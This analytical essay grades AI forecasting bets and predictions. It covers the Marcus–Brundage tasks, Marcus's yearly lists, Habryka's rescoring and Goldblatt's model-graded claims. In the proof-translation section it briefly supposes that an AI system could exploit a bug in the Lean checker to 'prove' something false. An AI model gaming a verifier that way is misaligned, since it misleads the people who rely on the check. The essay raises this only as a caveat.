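For an even chance of bug-free code, *m* can be no higher than 0.69, or about one bug in 14,400 lines. For a 90% chance, which is closer to what most people mean by "reliably", the rate can be no higher than one bug in 95,000 lines. A panel that applied the words literally would fail AI and nearly every human software team. Professionals do meet the standard if "bug-free" is read as "does what the user asked, with no faults that a competent tester finds".

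The formal proofs described below are unusual evidence for this task. They are computer code, some more than ten million lines long, that AI wrote from material in ordinary language, and a checking program accepts every line. But the checker identifies exactly when the AI has made an error, which a customer who wants a booking system for a dental practice can't do. The proofs show that AI can produce enormous amounts of correct code when correctness is precisely defined, but with a non-expert user, a large part of the job is finding out what "correct" means.

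The terms also exclude programs that merely glue together code from existing libraries. Nearly all modern software depends on libraries, so this exclusion too leaves much to the judges' discretion.

### Books and screenplays

Of the four hardest tasks, AI has the weakest claim to having met the two about writing. The author's verdict on the harder game forecast went against AI, even though it concerned much less ambitious writing than a Pulitzer winner.

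Some of the year's most impressive AI work was badly written. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper closest to her own research "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better exposition in future releases. Mathematicians often write badly too, and the model had not been asked for engaging prose. Still, the example shows that a system can solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades and yet not explain the solution clearly to one of them.

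Read literally, the book task requires both "Pulitzer-caliber" fiction and non-fiction, so a great novel alone would not earn the point. Fiction is the likelier success because a novel needs no sources. Prize-winning non-fiction usually rests on years of interviews and archival work, so a system would have to find out things that nobody had published. The screenplay task is hard to judge because people usually judge a screenplay by the finished film, and few studios would spend millions making one to settle a $22,000 bet.

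"Little or no human involvement" also needs a ruling. If an editor generates 1,000 novels and publishes the best one, a machine has written every word, but the editor has made the most important artistic decision. That objection would no longer apply if a second AI system chose the novel.

Judges can infer that a system for writing legal briefs is feasible from the abilities of its parts. But even a lenient judge should ask to see a great novel before accepting that AI can write one, because no list of parts includes what makes a novel great.

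### Scientific discoveries

The case that AI has met the task is much stronger for discovery than for books. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

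On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a very large class. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur, followed on 20 November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized version in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

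Few people would deny that these results are important enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) rates at least three of the October results at the level of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But the task asks for "scientific" discoveries of Nobel caliber, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Marcus can also point out that he and Brundage gave mathematics its own task. Brundage can answer that "caliber" refers to importance, and that John Nash won the 1994 economics prize for what was essentially a mathematical result.

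A more substantial objection is that success in mathematics is weaker evidence about the rest of science than the difficulty of the problems suggests. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and find out which one works. But a biologist with a new theory of aging has to wait for the results of experiments on mice.

AI has also produced results in physics. On 26 October, OpenAI announced work on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and on the Standard Model of particle physics. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) covers the release, which also included a disproof of a central conjecture about how long hard computing problems must take. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a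 November "candidate framework" for quantizing gravity. These results are theoretical, and the bet's judges have only months to assess them. The Nobel committee usually waits for experiments, and Peter Higgs received his prize 49 years after his paper.

The results must also be "paradigm-shifting", and some meet that requirement better than others. Moshkovitz described the Unique Games proof as inventing "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones her field had been using. OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function excluded zeros from part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. It was a great advance, but it apparently needed no new paradigm, because according to Leech and colleagues it mostly made two existing methods compatible.

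A paradigm also has to change how people work, which takes time. The day after the October release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its later manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

How much humans contributed varies by case. For the October papers, people supplied a list of about 4,000 major problems, and the model produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so outsiders cannot see how much guidance the others received. For the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies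 having seen that work. VentureBeat judges that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Posing a famous open problem seems a small contribution, since the problem is already in the textbooks, but supplying the strategy would be a large one. The same mathematical result could therefore pass or fail depending on a conversation the company hasn't published.

The bet also limits cost to about $1 million. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an ordinary October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each of the 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000, the total would be $4 million, or about $11,000 for each problem with a result, which is far below the limit. The Navier–Stokes run used up to 880,000 agent-hours, so it would fit the limit only if an agent-hour cost less than about $1.14. The zeta-function result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure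 either, and presumably cost much more than the others.

A lenient judge would count the task as met, treating mathematics as a science and the choice of problem as a minor matter. A strict judge would say that AI has made great discoveries in mathematics but has not yet made one in the natural sciences that changed how scientists think.

### Translating proofs

Proof translation is the only task with evidence strong enough to persuade a strict judge. Most of that evidence involves Lean, the formal language most popular among mathematicians.

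In spring 2026, AI was still bad at translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Meta claimed in May to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. That had changed by early September, when Anthropic announced that a group of its AI agents had translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Two months later, the company's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours.

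Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to work on a Lean proof of the same theorem, checked the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the 13.4 million lines compiled and passed a separate checking tool. He learned a good deal about what AI can now translate, but almost nothing about the theorem, which number theorists already believed.

In November the startup Axiom Math announced four more translations. The largest was the classification of finite simple groups. No single person had fully understood the theorem's proof, which fills tens of thousands of pages. The others were a huge algebraic geometry textbook, the Weil conjectures, and seven chapters of a book on cluster algebras. Johan Commelin, who directs a leading effort to build Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that the company had "done impressive things". By 10 November,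 Lean had also verified Harald Helfgott's proof of more than 500 pages that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott first announced the proof in 2013, but the early version had problems.

OpenAI's own proofs are more famous but less useful as evidence here. Its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day, but AI was translating a proof that AI had written. The task is about proofs in the mathematical literature, where a human author may skip steps that take the reader hours to work out. Fermat, the finite groups and Helfgott's book are much better tests of that.

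Nobody appears to have run the twenty-paper test on the amended terms. The published successes come from many areas, including number theory, algebra, geometry and analysis, but they were not randomly selected. "Arbitrary" means that someone other than the company should choose the papers, and a company that fails to translate a paper may not mention it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard says that around 45% of OpenAI's October papers have some Lean code. The rest may have been too hard to translate, or OpenAI may not have tried.

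Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable, but a system that encountered such an error in the twenty-paper test would have to repair the proof to translate it.

A successful check can also mislead, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. A person must confirm that this statement matches the paper's claim. In October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this across OpenAI's release, and a month later Xena warned that nobody had run the necessary tests systematically. OpenAI's recent disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a certain kind of four-dimensional space is unique, shows how a check can cover less than the papers claim. Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the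 conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers also state, among other things, that infinitely many counterexamples exist. A judge who wanted the full papers translated would not accept the single counterexample as a pass.

Lean has had bugs, and an AI system could in principle exploit one to "prove" something false. But as of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that anyone had needed to retract. OpenAI retracted three October papers over a sign error, but none of them had Lean code.

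The budget should be enough. Spread over twenty papers, it allows about $50,000 of computing and half a person-week for each. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million on Fermat, but few papers are nearly as long as that proof. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

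Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", but worry that a rushed effort to translate all of mathematics would do lasting damage to the field. Their concern is how useful the translations will be to mathematicians, whereas the bet requires only that a computer can check them.

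The evidence is good enough to count this task as met on either reading, although a very strict judge could insist on seeing the twenty papers first. The terms concern what is feasible, and independent experts have now accepted translations far longer and harder than the test is likely to include.

### The strict and lenient totals

In the strict column below, a task counts as met only if published evidence shows that AI could do it as worded. In the lenient column, vague words are read in AI's favor, and a reasonable inference from related abilities is enough. "Not shown" does not mean that AI has failed.

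| Task | What the verdict turns on | State of the evidence | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | No invented events, "know when to laugh" | No known trial on the bet's terms | Not shown | Met |
| 2. Novels | "Reliably" | No known trial on the bet's terms | Not shown | Met |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* quality | No known trial on the bet's terms | Not shown | Met |
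| 4. New video games | "Almost any" | Top scores on small puzzle games | Not shown | Met |
| 5. Legal briefs | "Persuasive", no invented cases | Careless filings failed; no known trial of a careful system | Not shown | Met |
| 6. Large programs | "Reliably", "bug-free" | Rapid progress, but no proof of reliability | Not shown | Met |
| 7. Books | "Pulitzer-caliber" | No convincing example | Not shown | Not shown |
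| 8. Screenplays | "Oscar-caliber" | No convincing example | Not shown | Not shown |
| 9. Discoveries | "Scientific", "little or no human involvement" | Historic results in mathematics, unconfirmed theory in physics | Not shown | Met |
| 10. Proofs | "Arbitrary" | Several huge translations accepted by experts; 20-paper test not run | Met | Met |
| **Total (Brundage needs 8)** | | | **1** | **8** |

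On a strict reading of the tasks, Marcus's "approximately zero" is still nearly right, though AI has since met one of them. On a lenient reading, Brundage has already won, a year early. Neither count is a good prediction of what a panel would decide. The lenient one requires seven generous rulings, four of them on tasks that nobody seems to have tried under the bet's conditions. If a panel ruled strictly on just one of those seven, Brundage would fall one short of the eight tasks he needs, and Marcus would win.

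If AI produces no convincing book or screenplay in 2027, Brundage will need all of the other eight tasks. Suppose the proofs task is certain to be met, and the panel is 90% likely to grant each of the six easier tasks and 50% likely to grant the discovery task. If these outcomes are independent, his chance of winning is 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 27%. Raising the probability for each of the six easier tasks to 95% increases his chance only to 37%.

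The discovery task is the most likely to decide the bet, and a result in biology, chemistry or experimental physics would help Brundage more than another theorem. The large program is the next biggest risk for him, because a skeptical judge could easily rule that it isn't "bug-free". A prize-worthy novel would let him lose one of the other tasks, and so would a prize-worthy screenplay.

Anyone willing to pay some readers and a few retired judges could settle the film, novel, obituary and legal brief tasks for much less than the bet allows. Brundage has more reason than Marcus to arrange these trials, because he needs nearly all of these points. If nobody runs the trials, he will have to persuade the panel that AI could have passed them.

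## Gary Marcus's yearly predictions and how others graded them

Bets like the one with Brundage take years to settle, but Marcus also makes predictions that come due every December. He posts them in his newsletter around the turn of the year, then grades them a year later when he posts the next list. Unlike Brooks, who wrote his tables once and kept them, Marcus chooses new questions each year. This keeps the questions current but also lets him drop one when the evidence goes against him.

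Marcus published an early list on Christmas Day 2022, with seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Two years later, he wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that they had largely held true for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. In the same post, he graded his predictions for 2024 and listed new ones for 2025.

### Seven predictions for 2024

In a tweet on 10 March 2024, Marcus summarized his seven main predictions for the year, without giving probabilities. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. By 2025 he was claiming seven out of seven, and that year he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people often discuss AI forecasts, for a critique. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of seven.

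Habryka inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or the inverted version looked more correct in retrospect. This is a good way to check whether a prediction could have failed. He also gave partial credit.

| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus's case | Habryka's inversion | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | There are many such models | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
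| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | GPT-5 never arrived, and new models were incremental | There was a massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | There is a price war | Companies do not have to keep cutting prices | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (lasting protection from competitors) for anyone | There is very little | A leading company can make large profits without worrying much about rivals | 0.8 |
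| No robust solution to hallucinations | There is still none | None needed, since he thought the prediction plainly true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption is far more limited than most people expected | Adoption is near zero, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Profits outside hardware are modest at best | Returns are very low or very high, or the profits go to very few companies or very many | 0.1 |

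Habryka thought someone could argue for four out of seven, but that five would be "seriously stretching things". Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said anyone could nitpick almost any other list the same way. Several people in the discussion sided with Marcus on particular items, and one was surprised to agree with him on almost all of them.

### Where the two scores part

The two scores differ by 3.75 points. The predictions about price wars and hallucinations account for none of that difference, and the prediction about moats accounts for only 0.2. Habryka had doubts about the moats prediction because the same few companies had stayed in front for years.

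Habryka and Marcus hardly disagree about the number of models. Using estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI, Habryka counted more than 20 models at the level of GPT-4, from over ten companies. Marcus accepted that his range was too low. He would have had the full point if he had written "7 or more". In defense of the prediction, he said that only about two such models existed when he made it, and that people were surprised when he said they would become widespread. A commenter replied that many people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens of them by mid-2023. Marcus thought the prediction bold and Habryka thought it timid because each compared it with what the people around him believed.

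Marcus and Habryka disagreed about the prediction of a massive advance partly because its wording was ambiguous. Marcus treated the words in brackets as the test, and OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024. Habryka treated them as an example, and he thought that reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were the biggest advance since the transformer. One commenter pointed out that on Marcus's reading, the grade would have flipped if OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

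The factual dispute was over how much the reasoning models had improved. One skeptic thought they failed in the same ways as older models and about as often. Another commenter noted that the o3 that OpenAI released was apparently not the model it had announced in December, so nobody outside the company knew what the December version could do beyond its test scores. Later events support Habryka's view, because the training used for reasoning models became standard in the leading models.

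Marcus was most annoyed at getting no credit for predicting that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024. He said that he had taken a risk, because practically everybody had thought it was imminent. Habryka doubted that anyone had expected it so soon. A third person looked up the prediction markets, which partly supported both. In late 2023 traders gave GPT-5 a 2% to 7% chance of appearing by the end of that year, but in January 2024 they put the chance of it appearing before 2025 at 76%. The squared error on that 76% forecast is 0.58, so Marcus was right on a question the market got badly wrong. However, his prediction also included the alternative "or disappointing GPT-5", so he could have claimed the point even if the model had appeared, as long as it had not impressed him.

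"Modest lasting corporate adoption" is hard to grade partly because it could mean either adoption that is modest and lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Habryka pointed out that nearly every company was trying to use AI. Marcus answered that trials are not adoption, and that many companies had not seen the returns they expected. Another commenter cited surveys in which use at work was growing by 38% to 145% a year. Growth rates do not show how many companies were still using the tools a year later, and data on that could settle the question. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with modest adoption in the longer run.

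The dispute over profits is mainly about whose profits count. Habryka included the chipmaker Nvidia and noted that it earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on operations. Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition, and a commenter who was otherwise critical of Marcus agreed that Marcus had plainly not meant the chipmakers. But Marcus also wrote that most of the other companies had lost money. If so, there was little profit to split seven to ten ways, and the second half of his prediction was wrong by his own evidence.

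Two of the 3.75 points therefore come from the items on advances and adoption, where clearer wording would have narrowed the dispute without ending it. Another 0.9 comes from the definition of profits, and 0.65 from how much credit a near miss deserves. A grader who gave half a point each for advances, adoption and profits, nothing for the number of models, and full marks for the other three would reach 4.5. One commenter pointed out that Marcus could easily have done better by predicting that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale training as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, though the commenter added that few of the people they knew would have disagreed with it.

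### What he admitted, and what he left out

Marcus praised himself in his review of 2024, but he also acknowledged mistakes. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one that valued it at more than $150 billion. He had suggested earlier, in an article for Communications of the ACM, that OpenAI could have trouble living up to a $29 billion valuation. He also admitted that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared, and that calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment was an overstatement, though he thought he deserved partial credit for that claim.

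Some of the successes Marcus lists show only that his ideas spread, which could happen whether or not they were true. For example, he counts it in his favor that news organizations took up his idea that AI might be "hitting a wall" and that his phrase "diminishing returns" became common.

The review also omits his most precise failed forecast. In August 2024, Marcus wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he regretted having just told *Wired* the bubble would collapse in 2025, because he now expected it "days or weeks from now, not months". The bubble did not collapse in that time. About five months later, in his list for 2025, he made a much weaker claim with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. The yearly lists do not mention the August forecast.

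### The seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025

For 2025, Marcus made 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. At the end of the year, he reported that 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions were correct. The table sorts those 17 by how likely each was to fail when he made it.

| High-confidence prediction for 2025 | Risk of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
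| No artificial general intelligence | Very low | Required a breakthrough within a year |
| Generative AI remains unreliable | Very low | True while any serious weakness lasts |
| Hallucinations continue | Very low | Nobody had a cure in sight |
| Reasoning errors continue | Very low | Same |
| Very little US consumer protection from generative AI, and much of the world looks to Europe for guidance | Very low, then unclear | The second half has no measure |
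| AI safety institutes have little legal authority | Very low | Only new laws could change it |
| Few if any radiologists replaced | Very low | Hospitals change slowly |
| Less than 10% of the workforce replaced, probably less than 5% | Very low | Required an enormous change in a single year |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Very low | Such cases take years |
| Power use rises, and few companies are open about it | Very low | Both were already true |
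| OpenAI previews products long before wide release | Very low | It was already doing so |
| Much hype about humanoid robots, but none remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | Very low | Required several breakthroughs |
| No single system solves more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Moderate | A prediction market gave a 28% chance that one would |
| Profits from AI models stay modest or nonexistent | Moderate | Sales were growing quickly |
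| AI agents are far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | Moderate | Companies were investing heavily in them |
| Driverless cars are limited to a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather | Moderate | Several conditions, each of which could fail |
| Three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3 | Uncertain | Three chances to fail, counted as one |

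In twelve of the 17 predictions, Marcus mostly forecast that something would stay the same for another year. These predictions also overlap. Those about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are nearly one prediction counted three times, and an AI with human-level abilities would have proved several of the others wrong at once. The prediction about agents is a better test, but its exception for narrow uses is generous. Agents that write software had become useful to many professionals by the end of 2025, and Marcus could call programming a narrow use, though a programmer would probably object.

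He did not name the prediction that failed. The item on regulation is the most likely candidate, because its claim about Europe is the weakest part of the low-risk group. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI law. The item containing three predictions about o3 is another possibility, since one error would make the whole item wrong. A strict grader might also mark the driverless cars item as wrong because Chinese companies were running driverless taxis in several cities.

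It matters which one it was. Marcus gave no percentages, but suppose that "high confidence" meant 95%. His Brier score would then be

(16 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 17 = 0.9425 / 17 ≈ 0.055.

Such a record is well calibrated, since a forecaster who is 95% sure of each of 17 predictions should expect to get 0.85 of them wrong on average. But the score means little without a baseline. Suppose a consensus forecaster gave 98% to the twelve very safe predictions and 75% to the other five. That forecaster would score 0.048 and beat Marcus if the miss was one of the five, but would score 0.075 and lose to him if it was one of the twelve. Readers cannot tell whether Marcus did better than such a forecaster until he says which prediction failed.

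Marcus deserves some credit for the one item with a market price, the Marcus–Brundage tasks. At 95% confidence, his squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.078 for a trader who accepted the market's 28%. A list of 17 questions like this one would have tested his judgment much better.

Marcus did not report a score for his eight less confident predictions, although some of them were riskier. He suggested that valuations might start to fall in 2025, but they did not generally do so. He also wrote, with low confidence, that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model, which he defined as a huge improvement in every area, as judged by a consensus of the field. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "totally screwed up" the release, and Marcus called the model underwhelming.

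This was probably a success, and a more interesting one than most of the 16. It is also better worded than the 2024 version, because the verdict depends on the model's quality rather than its name. Marcus made this change before Habryka criticized the earlier wording.

### The 2026 list so far

Marcus made "six or seven predictions" for 2026, and the last was about the other six. The table shows grades for six of the seven as of early December.

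| Prediction | Evidence so far | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | OpenAI's Greg Brockman says that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and Marcus disagrees | Open, and now a real dispute |
| Humanoid robots for the home are "all demo and very little product" | Brooks knew of no robot in July that could cope with a cluttered house and a step | Probably correct |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI increases | GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games | Correct, with no threshold |
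| 2025 becomes known as the year of the peak bubble | Record share sales in 2026, then a sharp fall in November | Probably wrong |
| The backlash grows, and AI is an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | Candidates of both parties campaigned on it | Correct |
| These predictions do worse than last year's | Depends on the rest | Likely to be correct |

Marcus carried the AGI prediction over from 2025 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with it. But in September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) argued with Brockman about a model he called impressive. He wrote that its ARC-AGI test scores did not prove it was AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

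Marcus still has a reasonable case under his 2022 definition, which requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's. But AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, so he can no longer treat this prediction as the safest on the list.

GPT-6 Astra also supported Marcus's prediction. He has argued for nearly a decade, often against hostile opponents, that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the system writes compact symbolic descriptions of a game's objects and controls as it plays. He admitted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was or how the system worked. The prediction is easy to grade because he said only that such work would escalate. It is harder to judge whether he had in mind a neural network that takes symbolic notes. Brooks's phrase "beyond deep learning" raised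 a similar question.

### When was the peak of the bubble?

Marcus predicted that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble" and that people would see it as the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He added that valuations might rise before they fell. Almost no movement in prices could prove this prediction wrong, because its outcome depends on what people later say about 2025.

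The prediction looks wrong on the ordinary meaning of "peak". SpaceX, which by then had invested heavily in AI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Tangermann. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows. That made the company worth over $1.3 trillion. It had hoped for $2 trillion, so investors had become more cautious, but they were still investing in generative AI.

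The evidence for his view comes mostly from November. Marcus dates the first big market fall to 5 November (*The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?*, 2026). A week later he calculated that over six months Nvidia had lost 29% of its value, the software company Oracle 35%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, 54% (*The great Generative AI unraveling*, 2026). On 16 November he wrote that the bubble looked to have "finally popped" (*Game over, man*, 2026). He added that Oracle was down around 61% since September 2025, when he had called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble".

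Oracle is his best example. It has fallen 61% since September 2025 and 35% in the last six months, so it had already lost about 40% of its value by May 2026 (0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60). He identified Oracle's peak well. But if the wider bubble popped in November 2026, as he says, it is hard to put the bubble's peak in 2025. He also conceded in November that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

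The cause of the fall also complicates the verdict. Marcus had argued for years that AI companies would fail to make profits because they all sold much the same thing. In November, he named the immediate causes as a scandal that had removed Nvidia's chief executive and the midterm election results. He connects these explanations by arguing that Nvidia had been financing weaker customers, who would be in trouble if it stopped. That is plausible, but a fall set off by a scandal is weaker evidence for his theory than one set off by disappointing profits.

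Prices have moved both ways since then. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) describes AI shares on 1 December as recovering from the sell-off. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 2.36% three days later, after a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* had also rated a deflating or bursting bubble as highly likely. If Marcus had predicted a fall in 2026 in general terms, he would have been closer to the truth, though he would have earned little credit for originality.

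### The midterms and the prediction about predictions

The midterm prediction was better. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on, focusing mostly on jobs, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that voters blamed on data centers. Marcus did not predict that AI would decide the result, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) suggests that it did not, except in some local races and ballot measures.

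Marcus also wrote that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, which cannot be proved wrong because it sets no date. He had been bolder in January, in his contribution to a *Politico Magazine* list of 15 unlikely events that could shape the year. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* describes his scenario, in which the AI bubble bursts, the public turns against the technology, and this hurts Trump. Much of that has happened, though contributors to a list of unlikely events are not necessarily predicting them.

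His seventh and last prediction was that the list would be less accurate than his 2025 list, which got 16 of 17 right, or 94%. His "happy reason" was that the field had become more open to new ideas and therefore harder to forecast. If all six of his other predictions come true, he beats the 2025 score, which makes the seventh wrong. If exactly one of the six fails, he falls below the 2025 score and the seventh is right, so he gets six out of seven in either case.

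### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

Marcus told Habryka that he would respond to a serious and balanced study of his predictions over time, going back to a 1998 article. David Goldblatt attempted something similar for a shorter period, using AI models to read the posts. He published a dataset on GitHub in March 2026. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, written as davegoldblatt, he reports that it covers 474 posts from Marcus's newsletter since May 2022. The posts contained 2,218 claims that he considered testable, which he scored against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

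Each record contains the claim in one sentence, its date, its type (such as descriptive or causal), its target, a verdict, and any deadline. Goldblatt graded the claims in two ways and then reconciled the results. In one, Anthropic's Claude graded all 2,218 claims using its built-in knowledge. In the other, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies. Goldblatt treated the second method as a conservative check on the first.

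He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong when there was enough evidence to judge, and that Marcus's best claims were specific and technical. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, he reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. The two procedures gave matching results for Marcus's warnings about security flaws, which were among his strongest claims. The evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made increasingly often as the contradictions accumulated.

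This pattern by subject is more useful than the overall score, which Goldblatt called "a distraction". Someone who publishes 60 obvious truths and 40 bold predictions, of which only ten come true, is right 70% of the time. Several commenters thought Marcus's total was inflated in this way. One found that the claims marked as supported included a complaint that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, and a remark that loads of things scale, but not all of them. Marcus may deserve credit for saying early that chatbots invent things, but the total credits him again for each post in which he repeats it.

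Marcus's repeated claims about the bubble count against him. Many of them probably had no deadline, and the absence of a crash by March 2026 could not refute a claim that one would happen eventually, so a grader who counted "not yet" as a contradiction was too harsh. A grader assessing the same claims in mid-November might have marked some of them as supported, which would have been too generous if the market then recovered.

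The more serious problem is that nobody can check the individual verdicts. Goldblatt states that models scored them all and that no human verified them. He stored no reasoning or sources for the Claude grades. One commenter pointed out that Claude had marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that government investigations provide evidence for the claim, but agreed that the dataset contains none of it. He accepted that his work was closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict, and invited people to report errors. Another commenter declined, saying that Goldblatt was asking strangers to do the checking he should have done himself.

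The second procedure doesn't fully solve this. Company documents are a poor source for claims that embarrass the company, and two language models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. They may also disagree for no good reason. Lenz, a vendor of automated fact-checking, compared how five leading models and search systems labeled the same claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. Pairs of them chose the same label between 53% and 75% of the time, with the highest agreement between two versions of the same model. A different grader could therefore change many individual verdicts, although broad differences between subjects might remain.

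Goldblatt also used language models to grade Marcus, whose main complaint is that language models are unreliable. Goldblatt acknowledged this circularity but did not fully resolve it. If the models can grade 2,218 claims well without supervision, that counts against Marcus's complaint, and if they can't, their finding that he is mostly right is weak evidence.

A human grader can avoid the circularity by writing out the argument for each verdict. Luu does this for another prominent skeptic in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, so a reader who disagrees about, say, Google's search business can see which step to dispute. This takes far longer per claim, so it is practical only for a small selection, which the grader has to choose. Goldblatt could keep all 2,218 claims and get some of the same benefit by having people check a random sample of 100 against named sources. If the true rate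 of wrong verdicts were 20%, the sample would give an estimate within about eight percentage points of it.

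## Bets settled by exams, benchmarks and other fixed tests

Marcus and Brundage will need a panel to decide what words like "reliably" mean. Other bettors have avoided most of that work by betting on the result of an exam, a benchmark or a similar fixed test. Skeptics have lost several of these bets, sometimes conceding years before the deadline. The bets they have won concern self-driving cars.

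### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, a writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought this was strongly overstated. They replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listing seven milestones and offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur by a set deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and asked for three-to-one odds in their favor for 1 January 2030.

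| Milestone | What Barnett later thought of it | State on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
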